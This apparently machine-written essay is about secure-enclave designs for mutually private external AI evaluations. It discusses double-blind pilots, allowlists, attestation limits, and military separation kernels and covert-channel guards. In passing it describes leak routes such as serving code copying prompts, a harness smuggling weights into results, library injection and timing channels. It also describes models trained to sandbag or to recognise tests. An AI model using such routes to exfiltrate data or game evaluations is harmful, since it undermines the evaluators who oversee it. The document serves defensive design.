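# Running a model owner's serving code and an evaluator's test harness as isolated compartments of a secure enclave

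## Two secrets, two codebases and one machine

An external evaluation of an AI model is a test by someone other than the company that built it. Governments and independent auditors run these tests to learn, for instance, whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Companies usually keep a leading model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its answers) secret, so the evaluator normally sends its questions over the internet to the company's servers. This protects the weights but does little to protect the evaluator's questions, which the servers receive in readable form. One solution is to run both parties' software on a machine that neither can look into.

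In 2024 the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, rehearsed such an evaluation. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the set-up. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a cloud server. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher who had started it, and shut down, without giving Anthropic the questions or the institute the weights.

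Both organisations, however, read and approved all the code that would run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) records that the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture and Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code. This openness does no harm with GPT-2. With an unreleased model and a serious weapons test, each side would want to hide its code as well as its data, and the two codebases would still have to work together on one machine.

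The *model owner* holds the weights and the code that runs them, and the *evaluator* brings the tests and wants the results. *Serving code* is the owner's software for turning prompts into answers, from request handling to the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processors (GPUs). The *harness* is the evaluator's software for sending the prompts, collecting the answers and scoring them. The *host* is whoever operates the machine, together with the privileged software they control, such as the hypervisor that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones.

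### What each side has to hide

| Party | Asset | Why hide it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights | Cost of training; misuse if stolen | Data |
| Model owner | Architecture | Competitors could copy it | Data and code |
| Model owner | Kernels, sampling and other serving code | Speed and quality that rivals lack | Code |
| Model owner | Safeguards | Details help people to get round them | Data and code |
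| Evaluator | Prompts | Training on them spoils the test; some are dangerous | Data |
| Evaluator | Answer keys | The same, more directly | Data |
| Evaluator | Scoring code | Owners could tune a model to the metric | Code |
| Evaluator | Method | A model could recognise the test | Mostly code |

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) covers most of these assets and the motives for protecting them. Code can be more valuable than it seems. The paper mentions FlashAttention, a faster way of computing one of the main operations in a language model, with a claimed speedup of 7.6 times. Its inventors published it, but a company that had kept a similar method secret would not want an evaluator's engineers to read the source code. Owners are also wary of sharing versions of a model without its safeguards, but evaluators of dangerous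 capabilities want those versions. According to Executive Gov, developers frequently supply them to CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

The evaluator's most obvious worry is contamination. Once test questions get into training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen them before. This can happen by accident, but an owner could also do it on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the owner could train the model to underperform on the particular tasks in a test, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

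Hiding the questions alone may not be enough. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to Volkswagen's cars, which had software that recognised the official US emissions test from signs such as steering position, speed and air pressure. The software relied only on the test procedure, which was public. A harness contains the same kind of information about an AI test, such as how many times it repeats a question, how it words its instructions and what it counts as success.

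Evaluators currently rely on owners' promises in place of secrecy. Some owners offer "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify it, or that owners apply it to evaluations. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld the fully private set. Evaluators who ask for the weights instead rarely get them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. Evaluators can insist on little, since most of these arrangements are voluntary and an owner can decline. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the UK institute might not get to test the two companies' new models at all.

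### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues put the conflict into set notation. Let $M$ be the model owner and $E$ the evaluator, and let $I_M$ and $I_E$ be the information each one has. "Information" is broad here: it covers facts, objects such as weights and datasets, and also assurances, such as the assurance that the model under test is the model on sale. Each party has a private set, $P_M \subset I_M$ and $P_E \subset I_E$, which it wants to keep from the other, so that

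$$P_M \cap I_E = \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap I_M = \emptyset.$$

The evaluator also requires $R_E \subset I_M$ from the owner, and the owner requires $R_M \subset I_E$ from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide, $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$, or if the owner requires something the evaluator wants to hide, $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$. When both hold, the problem is mutual.

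The conflict remains even if both parties want to cooperate. Suppose the owner hands over everything in $R_E$. The evaluator then knows $I_E \cup R_E$. The owner wanted to hide the part in $P_M \cap R_E$, which is not empty by assumption, so the owner's condition fails. Unless one of the sets changes, at least one party's condition must fail.

The evaluator mostly wants to inspect or compute with details of the model's architecture, its training data, its internal activations, and the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Some of these will stay in $R_E$ whatever anyone builds. The owner, by contrast, has no real use for the test questions during a test. It wants to be sure that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed bounds and not stealing the model. At present it can get that assurance by watching the evaluator's traffic, which exposes the questions. The main benefit of secure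 hardware here is that it could assure the owner in another way, which would remove the questions from $R_M$.

One objection is that $P_E$ should be small, because tests can be bad and outsiders can only criticise what they can see. Owners also know their models best. After an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped more had it known more about the audit's approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an owner can give much of this help by telling the evaluator more, without learning the test, and that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators' quality. They would also let the degree of secrecy vary with the subject. Permanent secrecy seems right for tests about weapons, but the case for it is weaker for ordinary benchmarks, whose questions still have to stay hidden until the test is over.

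### What an enclave does

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the host cannot read. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. The processor provides this protection largely through encryption. It decrypts data as it reads them from memory, works on them inside the protected environment, and encrypts them again on the way out, using a key that no software can obtain. If a hospital rents a cloud server and analyses patient records in an enclave, an administrator at the cloud company who copies the server's memory gets the records as scrambled bytes.

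Early enclaves held a single program, which developers often had to rewrite to fit. A *confidential VM* is an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the common kinds. The hospital can move its existing database server into one without changing the database.

Encryption does little to protect data if the enclave is running the wrong program. A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the enclave, a short number that in practice only that exact software produces. Changing one character of the hospital's analysis program gives a completely different measurement.

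*Attestation* lets a remote party check the measurement. The chip derives a signing key from secrets installed at the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate that key. The hospital sends a fresh random number and receives a signed report containing that number, the measurement, and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The random number rules out an old report, the signature rules out a fake chip, and the public key lets the hospital encrypt its records so that only the measured software can decrypt them.

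The *trusted computing base* is everything whose failure would break the guarantee. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, divides it into a manufacturer's part (the chip and its firmware) and a user's part (the software inside the enclave). An enclave removes the cloud company's hypervisor from the list, but plenty remains. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the example of an enclave whose operating system still accepts remote logins: an administrator could obtain a perfectly genuine report, log in afterwards and change the code. The hardware has worked as designed and the data are gone. (Physical attacks and side-channel attacks can defeat the hardware too.)

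A *covert channel* is a way of sending information through something not meant to carry it. The term comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), and the standard example is system load. A program with no network connection can compute hard for a second to signal a 1 and idle for a second to signal a 0. Another program on the same machine can read the message by measuring how its own work slows down and speeds up.

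Lampson's note, now half a century old, considers a customer with confidential data and a service that may be a proprietary program, roles very close to those of an evaluator and a model owner. He observed that a service that computes wrongly leaves evidence in its outputs, whereas one that leaks generally leaves none. Likewise, an evaluator whose benchmark has leaked might notice only years later, from scores that look too good, and might never be sure. Lampson set aside the problem of protecting the service from its customer, but an evaluation has to protect each party from the other.

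### Why one enclave does not serve two strangers

All three properties in the Consortium's definition concern *unauthorised* parties, such as the host's operating system, its administrators and the owner of the hardware. If the serving code and the harness run in the same confidential VM, both are inside the boundary that separates the workload from those parties. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) states that a standard confidential VM hides its workload from the host but assumes that everything within it is mutually trusted.

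In *Erebor*, Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025) consider a company that processes clients' data inside a confidential VM and would like to keep a copy. If the company controls the VM's operating system, that system can read the data from the program's memory. The program itself can write the data to disk, send them over the network or, less visibly, encode them in the arguments and frequency of its requests to the operating system. Serving code could leak an evaluator's prompts in the same ways, because the model cannot answer prompts that it receives only in encrypted form. A harness with administrator rights in the shared VM could also read the model's weights from memory and write them to a file labelled "results".

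The standard solution is for both parties to read all the code before they send any data. Trask, Messing and colleagues, who piloted an enclave test of a Google Gemini model on private prompts, explain it with the Millionaires' Problem. Two millionaires want to know which is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One starts an enclave running a short open-source program that takes in two numbers, reports whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Each millionaire sends a balance only after both have read the program and checked by attestation that the enclave is running it.

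This works because the only secrets are the two numbers. In an evaluation, the secrets include programs, and attestation loses most of its value to the party that can't see the code, because a measurement identifies a program without showing what it does. If the evaluator has the owner's source code, it can build the program itself and compare the hashes to confirm what is running. If the source is secret, the evaluator learns only that some fixed program is running and will not change. That program could still copy out every prompt. The owner has the same problem with the evaluator's harness.

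ANSSI notes that a processor needs unencrypted code to start from, so the confidentiality of the code is not automatic. The enclave can start with a small, readable program that fetches the secret code from encrypted storage. This keeps the code secret while it is delivered, but it does not settle whether the other party should accept code it has never read.

### Two compartments and a monitor

The alternative is to limit what the hidden code could do if it were dishonest, rather than try to establish that it is honest. The owner's weights and serving code go into one *compartment*, a part of the enclave system with its own memory and its own measurement, and the evaluator's prompts, answer keys and harness go into another. A small trusted program, the *monitor*, prevents each compartment from accessing the other's memory, the network or the disk. It allows only one channel between them,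 which carries prompts to the owner's compartment and answers back, and one exit, for the agreed results. A *guard* on the channel and another at the exit inspect or reshape every message, for instance by fixing its format and length. Before launch, the parties agree on a *launch policy* that specifies which components run, how they connect and who receives which output. Both parties read the monitor, the guards and the policy, but not each other's code.

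Thijsman and colleagues' system has much of this structure. The participants first negotiate a document that lists the components, the permitted channels between them and the authorised outputs. Attestation covers this document, so each participant can check it before sending anything. Software inside the confidential VM blocks every undeclared connection. Both sides therefore need to read and trust only the code that enforces the rules, rather than two whole codebases, although that code still includes an operating system kernel and a runtime.

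Their system controls which channels exist but does not examine what passes along them, so it falls short of the outline above. The harness has to receive the model's answers and send something to the evaluator, so a dishonest harness could hide information about the model in a results file that it is allowed to send. The serving code has to see the prompts, so any score, error log or bill for computing time sent to the owner could reveal a little about them. Blocking all output would stop both leaks, but it would also prevent anyone from learning how the model did.

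## Sharing one enclave after code review: what the pilots did

The organisations that have piloted this kind of evaluation put both codebases into one undivided enclave, after each side had approved what the other wanted to run. This arrangement needs no monitor or guards.

Double-blind evaluation, from Trask, Messing and colleagues, is the most developed procedure for doing this when parts of the code are secret. It uses PySyft, OpenMined's open-source Python software for running computations on data that another organisation holds.

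### The double-blind procedure

1. The model owner gathers the weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers the test questions and the evaluation code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them launches a GPU enclave, usually at a cloud company, and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
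4. If the two codebases have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock version of its model or benchmark, which the other downloads and writes code against. If the model has a standard interface, the owner can simply name it.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and its code, with the secret passages of the code redacted.
6. Each party receives the other's redacted code, along with confirmation from a program called syft-restrict that the hidden passages call only functions on an agreed list (the allowlist). It reads the rest and approves or refuses.
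7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

A mock has the same form as the real thing but invented contents. A mock of a table of biology questions, for example, would have the same columns but made-up questions, so the model owner's engineers could check that their code accepts the table without seeing the real questions. Both sides upload their real secrets before approving each other's code, so they rely on PySyft to run nothing until both have approved.

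### The argument for redaction

Every program consists of functions, which consist of smaller functions, and at some point the pieces are too elementary to be anyone's secret. Nobody owns the addition of two tables of numbers. A language model written in a public library such as PyTorch or JAX is a long series of such operations. The owner's secret is which operations the model uses, in what order and at what sizes. Trask, Messing and colleagues conclude that the owner can black out those lines, provided that the enclave guarantees what kind of functions they call. The argument runs:

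1. The hidden code does nothing except call functions on the allowlist.
2. No function on the allowlist sends data out of the enclave, or writes them to a place from which something else will send them.
3. So the hidden code sends no data out of the enclave.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and they are believable for a model written entirely in PyTorch's own functions. The list of allowed functions would include matrix multiplication and leave out anything that opens a network connection or saves a file. It would also have to leave out some less obvious functions, such as the one PyTorch uses to load saved models. For years, that function could by default run code stored inside the file, and in an evaluation that file would hold the owner's secret weights.

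Commercial serving code rarely uses only public functions, because owners write their own faster kernels. In Python source code, a custom kernel appears as a call to a single function. A check on function calls can identify that function's name, but the name is not reliable evidence of what the compiled code does. If the parties leave the kernel off the list, the owner has to rewrite that part of the model with public functions, which makes it slower. If they put it on the list, the evaluator has to take the owner's word for the second premise.

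Native extensions are a bigger problem. They are compiled code, often written in C++, that a Python program loads into its own process. They can access anything the operating system allows that process to have, including files and network connections, without calling another Python function. A GPU kernel can do less, since it normally cannot open a network connection, but it can still copy prompts into memory from which other code sends them out.

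Native code can also enter the enclave without appearing in the approved source. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues in WhatsApp's enclave system, eight of them high-severity. One concerned configuration files that the system loaded after the enclave had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have added the setting LD_PRELOAD to these files, making the operating system load a library of the insider's choice when a program started. The measurement and the approved source code would have stayed the same.

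One remedy is to check what the code does while it runs, as well as which functions it names. *safepyrun* (Howard, 2026), an unrelated tool that lets language models execute Python "safely(ish)", has an allowlist and also blocks network access, new processes and file writes outside approved folders. But it lifts those blocks inside any function the user has marked as trusted, so a custom kernel on the trusted list would again escape the check.

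Even if all its premises hold, the allowlist protects the evaluator better than it protects the owner. The serving code sees the evaluator's prompts, but its legitimate output goes back to the evaluator, so blocking every other route largely protects the prompts. The harness's legitimate output also goes to the evaluator, so a harness that can reach the weights could leak them. For example, selecting the first thousand numbers from a table is a harmless operation that would be on anyone's list, but the evaluator could use it to steal weights by writing them into the results. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the evaluator's list should contain only functions that do not leak intellectual property, but whether selecting numbers leaks anything depends on which numbers they are. To prevent such leaks, the owner needs either a barrier between the harness and the weights or a tight limit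 on the size of the results, and an allowlist of functions provides neither.

The check also provides little evidence that the hidden code runs the model faithfully. Using only approved arithmetic, the code could recognise a familiar style of test question and switch to a more cautious set of weights, which would make the score wrong without anything leaving the enclave.

### The 2024 rehearsal

Anthropic and the UK institute rehearsed with GPT-2 and five rows of biology data, without redacting anything. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it, each organisation set up its own server to hold its assets and mock versions of them. The enclave was a third machine, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with AMD SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100 GPU. A researcher wrote the test against the mocks and submitted it with policies on its inputs, its outputs and how it would run.

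With everyone on one call, the whole process, including code review, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent nearly all the remaining time writing and agreeing to the computation, which ran a five-row test on a public model. A production serving stack contains far more code than anyone could read on a call. Two years later, Trask, Messing and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead, as the main bottleneck.

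### Gemini in 2026

In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, through the procedure. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

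AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They were from its reserve set, which no model had ever processed, and were meant to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm, among other things. Singapore's institute brought a private set of prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

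Trask, Messing and colleagues ran the model on a single H100 GPU in a Google Cloud confidential VM protected by Intel TDX. Google's own model server answered the prompts. It communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on one machine without a network, so the serving code probably ran as a separate process from PySyft. Both ran in the same confidential VM.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. The enclave apparently did not have to run any secret scoring code, which made the evaluator's side of the problem much easier. The pilots showed that an evaluation could run with two organisations' real secrets in one enclave, but Trask, Messing and colleagues publish no scores, prompt counts or running times.

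The report acknowledges three weaknesses, the first of which directly affects the argument for redaction. The plan was to run Gemini using only layers from open-source libraries, so that the allowlist could cover all the hidden code. Replacing Google's proprietary methods required more engineering than the project could take on, so some of the code was neither open to inspection nor on an allowlist. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up, so its confidence that this code would not copy the prompts rested partly on trust in Google.

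The second weakness concerns the guest operating system, which runs inside the confidential VM. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes Google's private signing keys as an input, so nobody outside Google can compile the source and get the same hash.

Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, while Google also owned the model and operated the cloud.

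Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and the report's abstract refers to cryptographic guarantees. These claims are too strong for what the pilots did. The pilots are good evidence against accidental contamination through ordinary logs. Encryption and attestation gave the evaluator some protection against an owner determined to extract the prompts, but some of the code was unread and the chain of verification ran through the owner's company. AVERI's decision to accept this seems reasonable for a first trial with a small model, though an evaluator with test questions about building weapons might decide otherwise.

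### Speed and access to the model's internals

Trask, Messing and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they take that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article. McCann-Sayles and Verma report measurements for a larger model in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026), but they work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave. The test, a project of the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. Turning on the confidential mode slowed ordinary inference by 6.7%. With a tool for studying the model's internals attached, the slowdown was 33.4%.

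The tool was vllm-lens, from the UK institute. It attaches small pieces of Python, called hooks, that copy the model's activations (the numbers passing from layer to layer) as it runs. A GPU normally records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them on a single command, so that it doesn't have to wait for instructions. The hooks do not run during a replay, so vllm-lens turns recording off. Each operation then needs its own command over the link between the processor and the GPU, which confidential mode encrypts. In a separate test, McCann-Sayles and Verma turned recording off without attaching the hooks and measured a slowdown of 33.1%, compared with 38.3% with the hooks. A version that copied the activations without hooks could probably avoid much of the slowdown.

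Sharing an enclave makes the most sense for tests like this. The evaluator's hooks have to run inside the owner's serving program, where a boundary between the two codebases would get in the way. The hooks also expose much more of the model than its answers do, so the owner has more reason to read the evaluator's code.

### Approval and isolation

A flaw in PySyft shows that approving code does not isolate it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, covers all versions up to 0.9.5. In those versions, a user with few privileges could submit a Python function, and once somebody approved it, the server ran it inside its own process. The server used Python's `exec` and `eval`, which execute text as though it were part of the program that called them, so the approved function could run any Python code with the server's access. PySyft did not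 check submissions for dangerous operations such as opening files or launching commands. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and listed no fix when GitLab updated it in May.

An attacker would need to get code approved to exploit this, so the reviewer is the only defence. Missing one harmful line among several thousand exposes the whole server, and a reviewer of redacted code may be unable to see that line. In a properly isolated process, the same line would fail even if nobody had noticed it.

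The Gemini pilots used version 0.10 of PySyft, which the entry does not list as affected, so the flaw is not evidence that the pilots were vulnerable. OpenMined promises "sandboxed Python virtual environments" for approved jobs in a rewritten version of the software, according to its *PySyft* project page. A Python virtual environment only keeps one project's libraries separate from another's, so security depends on the sandbox.

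### Choosing who reads the code

Code review is simplest if the evaluator has no secrets. Sun and Choi, in *ManaTEE*, describe an open-source system, begun at TikTok, for an owner who wants to prove a model's performance without revealing the model. The owner and the evaluator agree on an evaluation script. An enclave runs it and signs the results along with hashes of the model and the script, so the owner cannot swap either one afterwards. Sun and Choi claim that even a malicious script could not leak the model, but they do not explain what would stop a script from writing the weights into its results. The owner's protection therefore seems to depend on reading the script first, so this approach only works for public benchmarks.

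In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator shows its code and dataset to a regulator, and the two agree on them. The model owner sees neither, and the evaluator does not see the weights. The owner's code goes into the enclave's measured starting software if it is public, where anyone can inspect it, and runs unread in a sandbox if it is secret. The enclave produces one aggregated result and publishes a signed statement that ties it to hashes of the model, the audit code and the data. Users can later check that they are talking to the version that got that result.

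The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which meant doing without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They repeated the tests on ordinary machines:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
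|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about a tenth, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger rented machine with some cores the audit could not use. Most of the expense came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that ratio matches the ordinary four-core machine. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and the measurements on GLM-5.1 suggest it could be far lower.

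The prototype did not test secret serving code, since both Llama and the software that ran it were public. The sandbox would help with secret code, because it stops untrusted code from tampering with the software that measures and signs. But Schnabl and colleagues appear to run the audit code and the model together in one sandbox. If so, nothing in it stops the audit code from reading the weights or the owner's code from reading the questions. The weights would then be safe from a dishonest audit program mainly because only one aggregated result can leave.

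## Separation kernels and cross-domain guards: the military precedents

Armed forces met a similar problem decades earlier. They needed to process secret and less secret data together, often with software too large for anyone to verify. One solution is to use a separate computer for each level of secrecy, but this is expensive and slows data sharing. From around 1980, researchers worked out how to get the same protection from one machine.

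### One machine that behaves like several

The usual tool at the time was a security kernel, a small operating system core that enforced one rule on all the software above it: information may flow from less secret to more secret, but never back. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, objected that real systems repeatedly have to break this rule. A program that manages a shared printer has to read files at every level, so it runs at the highest one. The rule then forbids it from deleting a less secret file after printing it, because deleting counts as writing downwards. Designers therefore exempted such programs from the rule, and had to verify them as well as the kernel, without an agreed account of what to prove.

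Rushby proposed starting from a system of physically separate computers joined by a few known wires. A program with no wire to the network cannot send anything to it, however badly or maliciously the program was written. Only the components on sensitive wires need careful checking. A *separation kernel* reproduces this arrangement on a single processor. It provides the declared wires and gives each program an environment that the program cannot distinguish from a machine of its own. The kernel does not track which data are secret.

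Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network. A "red" component handles the readable data and a "black" component handles the network. Data go from red to black through an encryption unit, but the two sides also have to exchange message headers in readable form, so a second wire bypasses the encryption. The red software is too large and complex to verify, and might send readable data down the bypass. Rushby puts a small "censor" on that wire, which checks that each message looks like a legitimate header. This is close to the arrangement proposed here for AI evaluations, where the serving code is the unverified component and a guard acts as the censor.

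A British defence laboratory had already built a working separation kernel, the Secure User Environment, which ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and occupied about 5,000 words of memory. The designers kept it small by giving each program a fixed area of memory and letting it run until it yielded the processor. They also banned direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor's protection. GPUs depend on direct memory access, so a modern monitor cannot ban it.

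To verify the kernel, Rushby imagines cutting the wires between programs. In software, a wire between programs A and B is a shared object, X, that A writes and B reads. He cuts it by replacing A's references to X with references to a new object, X₁, and B's with references to another, X₂. If the altered system completely isolates A from B, then X was the only channel between them in the original.

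Proving isolation requires a precise definition of it. Let $V_R(s)$ be the part of the machine's state $s$ that the red program can see, and $V_B(s)$ the part that the black program can see. When the machine performs an operation $f$ for red, two conditions must hold:

$$V_R(f(s)) = f_R(V_R(s)) \quad \text{and} \quad V_B(f(s)) = V_B(s).$$

The first condition requires the effect on red to match that of an operation $f_R$ on a private machine. The second requires the state visible to black to stay unchanged. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. For example, black's devices must not change the state visible to red.

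Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, built this into a three-layer structure with the separation mechanism at the bottom. The approach later became known as MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security). In a MILS system, the kernel keeps programs separate, and small trusted components above it control what may pass between those programs.

### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, of the research institute SRI, defined in general terms what such a system should achieve. In SRI's summary, one part of a system is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

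Suppose High, a user with secrets, and Low, a user without clearance, share a printer that numbers its jobs. Low prints a page and gets job number 7. Low prints again and gets number 9, so Low can tell that High printed in between. High can use this to send Low one bit at a time, by printing or not printing. If the printer keeps a separate count for each user, Low's second job is number 8 whatever High does.

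More formally, let $w$ be any sequence of commands from the two users, let $\text{purge}_H(w)$ be the same sequence with High's commands deleted, and let $\text{out}_L(w)$ be what Low sees at the end. High does not interfere with Low if, for every $w$,

$$\text{out}_L(w) = \text{out}_L(\text{purge}_H(w)).$$

This condition rules out both deliberate signals and accidental leaks through any route that the description of the system includes. Information can still leak through routes the description omits. For example, if High's job occupies the printer for a minute, Low's page comes out with the right number but late, and this would still count as secure in a model of the printer that has no clock.

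The definition also concerns what High *does*, so it can miss a secret that is already in memory. Suppose the harness had a command to read the model's weights. The command would return the same numbers whether or not the owner's code had done anything, so the harness could steal the model and still pass the test above. One remedy is to count loading the weights as the owner's first command, so that deleting it changes what the harness reads. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, discusses related extensions that protect what High produces, and finds it hard to decide which causes a security definition should count.

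Strict noninterference is also too strong for most useful systems. In the encryption device, the red component's data have to affect what reaches the network, though only through the encryption unit or the censor. Rushby's later work therefore allowed *intransitive* policies, under which A may influence B, and B may influence C, but A may not influence C directly. Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, considers this the accepted extension of the original idea. Such a policy fits an evaluation well, because the harness may influence the serving code only through a guard. But a proof of the policy establishes only that everything goes through the guard, and puts no limit on what the guard lets through.

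### Diodes and guards

The simplest device for a wire is a *data diode*, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A diode from Low to High lets a secret system take in public data without any way to send secrets back. The drawback is poor reliability. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) explains that a sender that gets no acknowledgement cannot tell whether its message arrived or whether the receiver has crashed.

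When messages have to travel both ways between two systems, the connection needs a guard. Rushby describes an early one, the ACCAT Guard, which connected a highly classified system to a less classified one. Messages passed freely up to the more classified system, but a human "Security Watch Officer" viewed each downward message on a screen and decided whether to release it. The guard's builders had used a security kernel that allowed only upward flow, so every downward message needed programs that were exempt from the kernel's rule. Verifying those programs took far more effort than the builders had planned.

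### How the Pump works

The US Naval Research Laboratory designed the Pump for a narrower job. It carries messages from Low to High, like a diode, but also returns acknowledgements, which the Low system uses to determine when to send the next message and when to resend an earlier one.

The timing of acknowledgements can leak information from High to Low. Suppose an ordinary relay stores Low's messages in a buffer until High collects them, and someone has planted malicious programs on both sides. High's program stops collecting until the buffer is full. The relay can then accept a new message from Low only when High removes an old one, so High's program controls when Low gets its acknowledgement. It can send bits to Low by varying the wait, for example using a short wait for 0 and one twice as long for 1.

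Kang and Moskowitz calculate how much this channel can carry. Let $\theta$ be the shortest possible wait. The number of different signals that take a total time $k$ is $N(k) = N(k-\theta) + N(k-2\theta)$, because each signal ends in either a short wait or a long one. This is the Fibonacci recurrence, and it gives a capacity of

$$C = \frac{1}{\theta}\log_2\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx \frac{0.69}{\theta}$$

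bits per unit of time. Using more than two lengths of wait raises the capacity towards $1/\theta$.

The Pump breaks the link between High's timing and Low's:

1. Low sends a message to the Pump, keeps a copy and waits.
2. The Pump puts the message in its buffer as soon as there is space.
3. The Pump waits for a random time and then sends Low an acknowledgement. Low deletes its copy and can send the next message.
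4. Separately, the Pump passes the oldest message in the buffer to High, waits for High's acknowledgement and deletes the message. If none arrives in time, it sends the message again.
5. The Pump records how long High took, and updates a moving average of High's last $m$ response times. It uses this average to set the random delays in step 3.

Low's average wait is $\bar L = \bar A + O + q\bar s$, where $\bar A$ is the average random delay, $O$ is the fixed time for handling a message, $q$ is the probability that the buffer is full and $\bar s$ is the average wait for space when it is full. The Pump sets $\bar A$ so that $\bar L$ roughly equals High's average response time. A shorter average wait would fill the buffer and expose High's timing again, while a longer one would leave both sides idle. In normal use, Low therefore sends about as fast as High can receive, so the protection barely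 reduces throughput.

The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If delays were capped at, say, ten milliseconds, High could stall for longer than that, and the extra wait would reveal a signal to Low. The moving average also discourages stalling, because High has to slow down to fill the buffer, which raises the average and slows Low's acknowledgements for many later messages.

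Kang and Moskowitz reduce the worst-case capacity from $1/O$ to $1/(nO)$ for a buffer of $n$ messages and an average taken over at least $n$ messages. With a handling time $O$ of one millisecond and a buffer of 100 messages, the capacity falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. The bound is partly a matter of judgement, because High could also signal by shifting the average itself. Kang and Moskowitz do not fully analyse this attack and write only that they "feel" the bound still holds.

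Whether 10 bits per second is acceptable depends on the size of the secret. At that rate, a model with 744 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take nearly 19,000 years to leak. But in a day the channel can carry about 108 kilobytes, enough for several hundred short test questions. Slow covert channels are therefore mainly a danger to the evaluator's test questions and the owner's smaller secrets, such as the instructions given to the model.

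Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck report in *The Pump* that the laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004, that about 60 were in use, and that defence customers paid $3,000 for each. Certifying the device took considerable work. Holmgren and Rich spent most of their naval master's thesis, *Metric Methodology for the Creation of Environments and Processes* (2003), drafting the security requirements and paperwork.

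### The record on assurance

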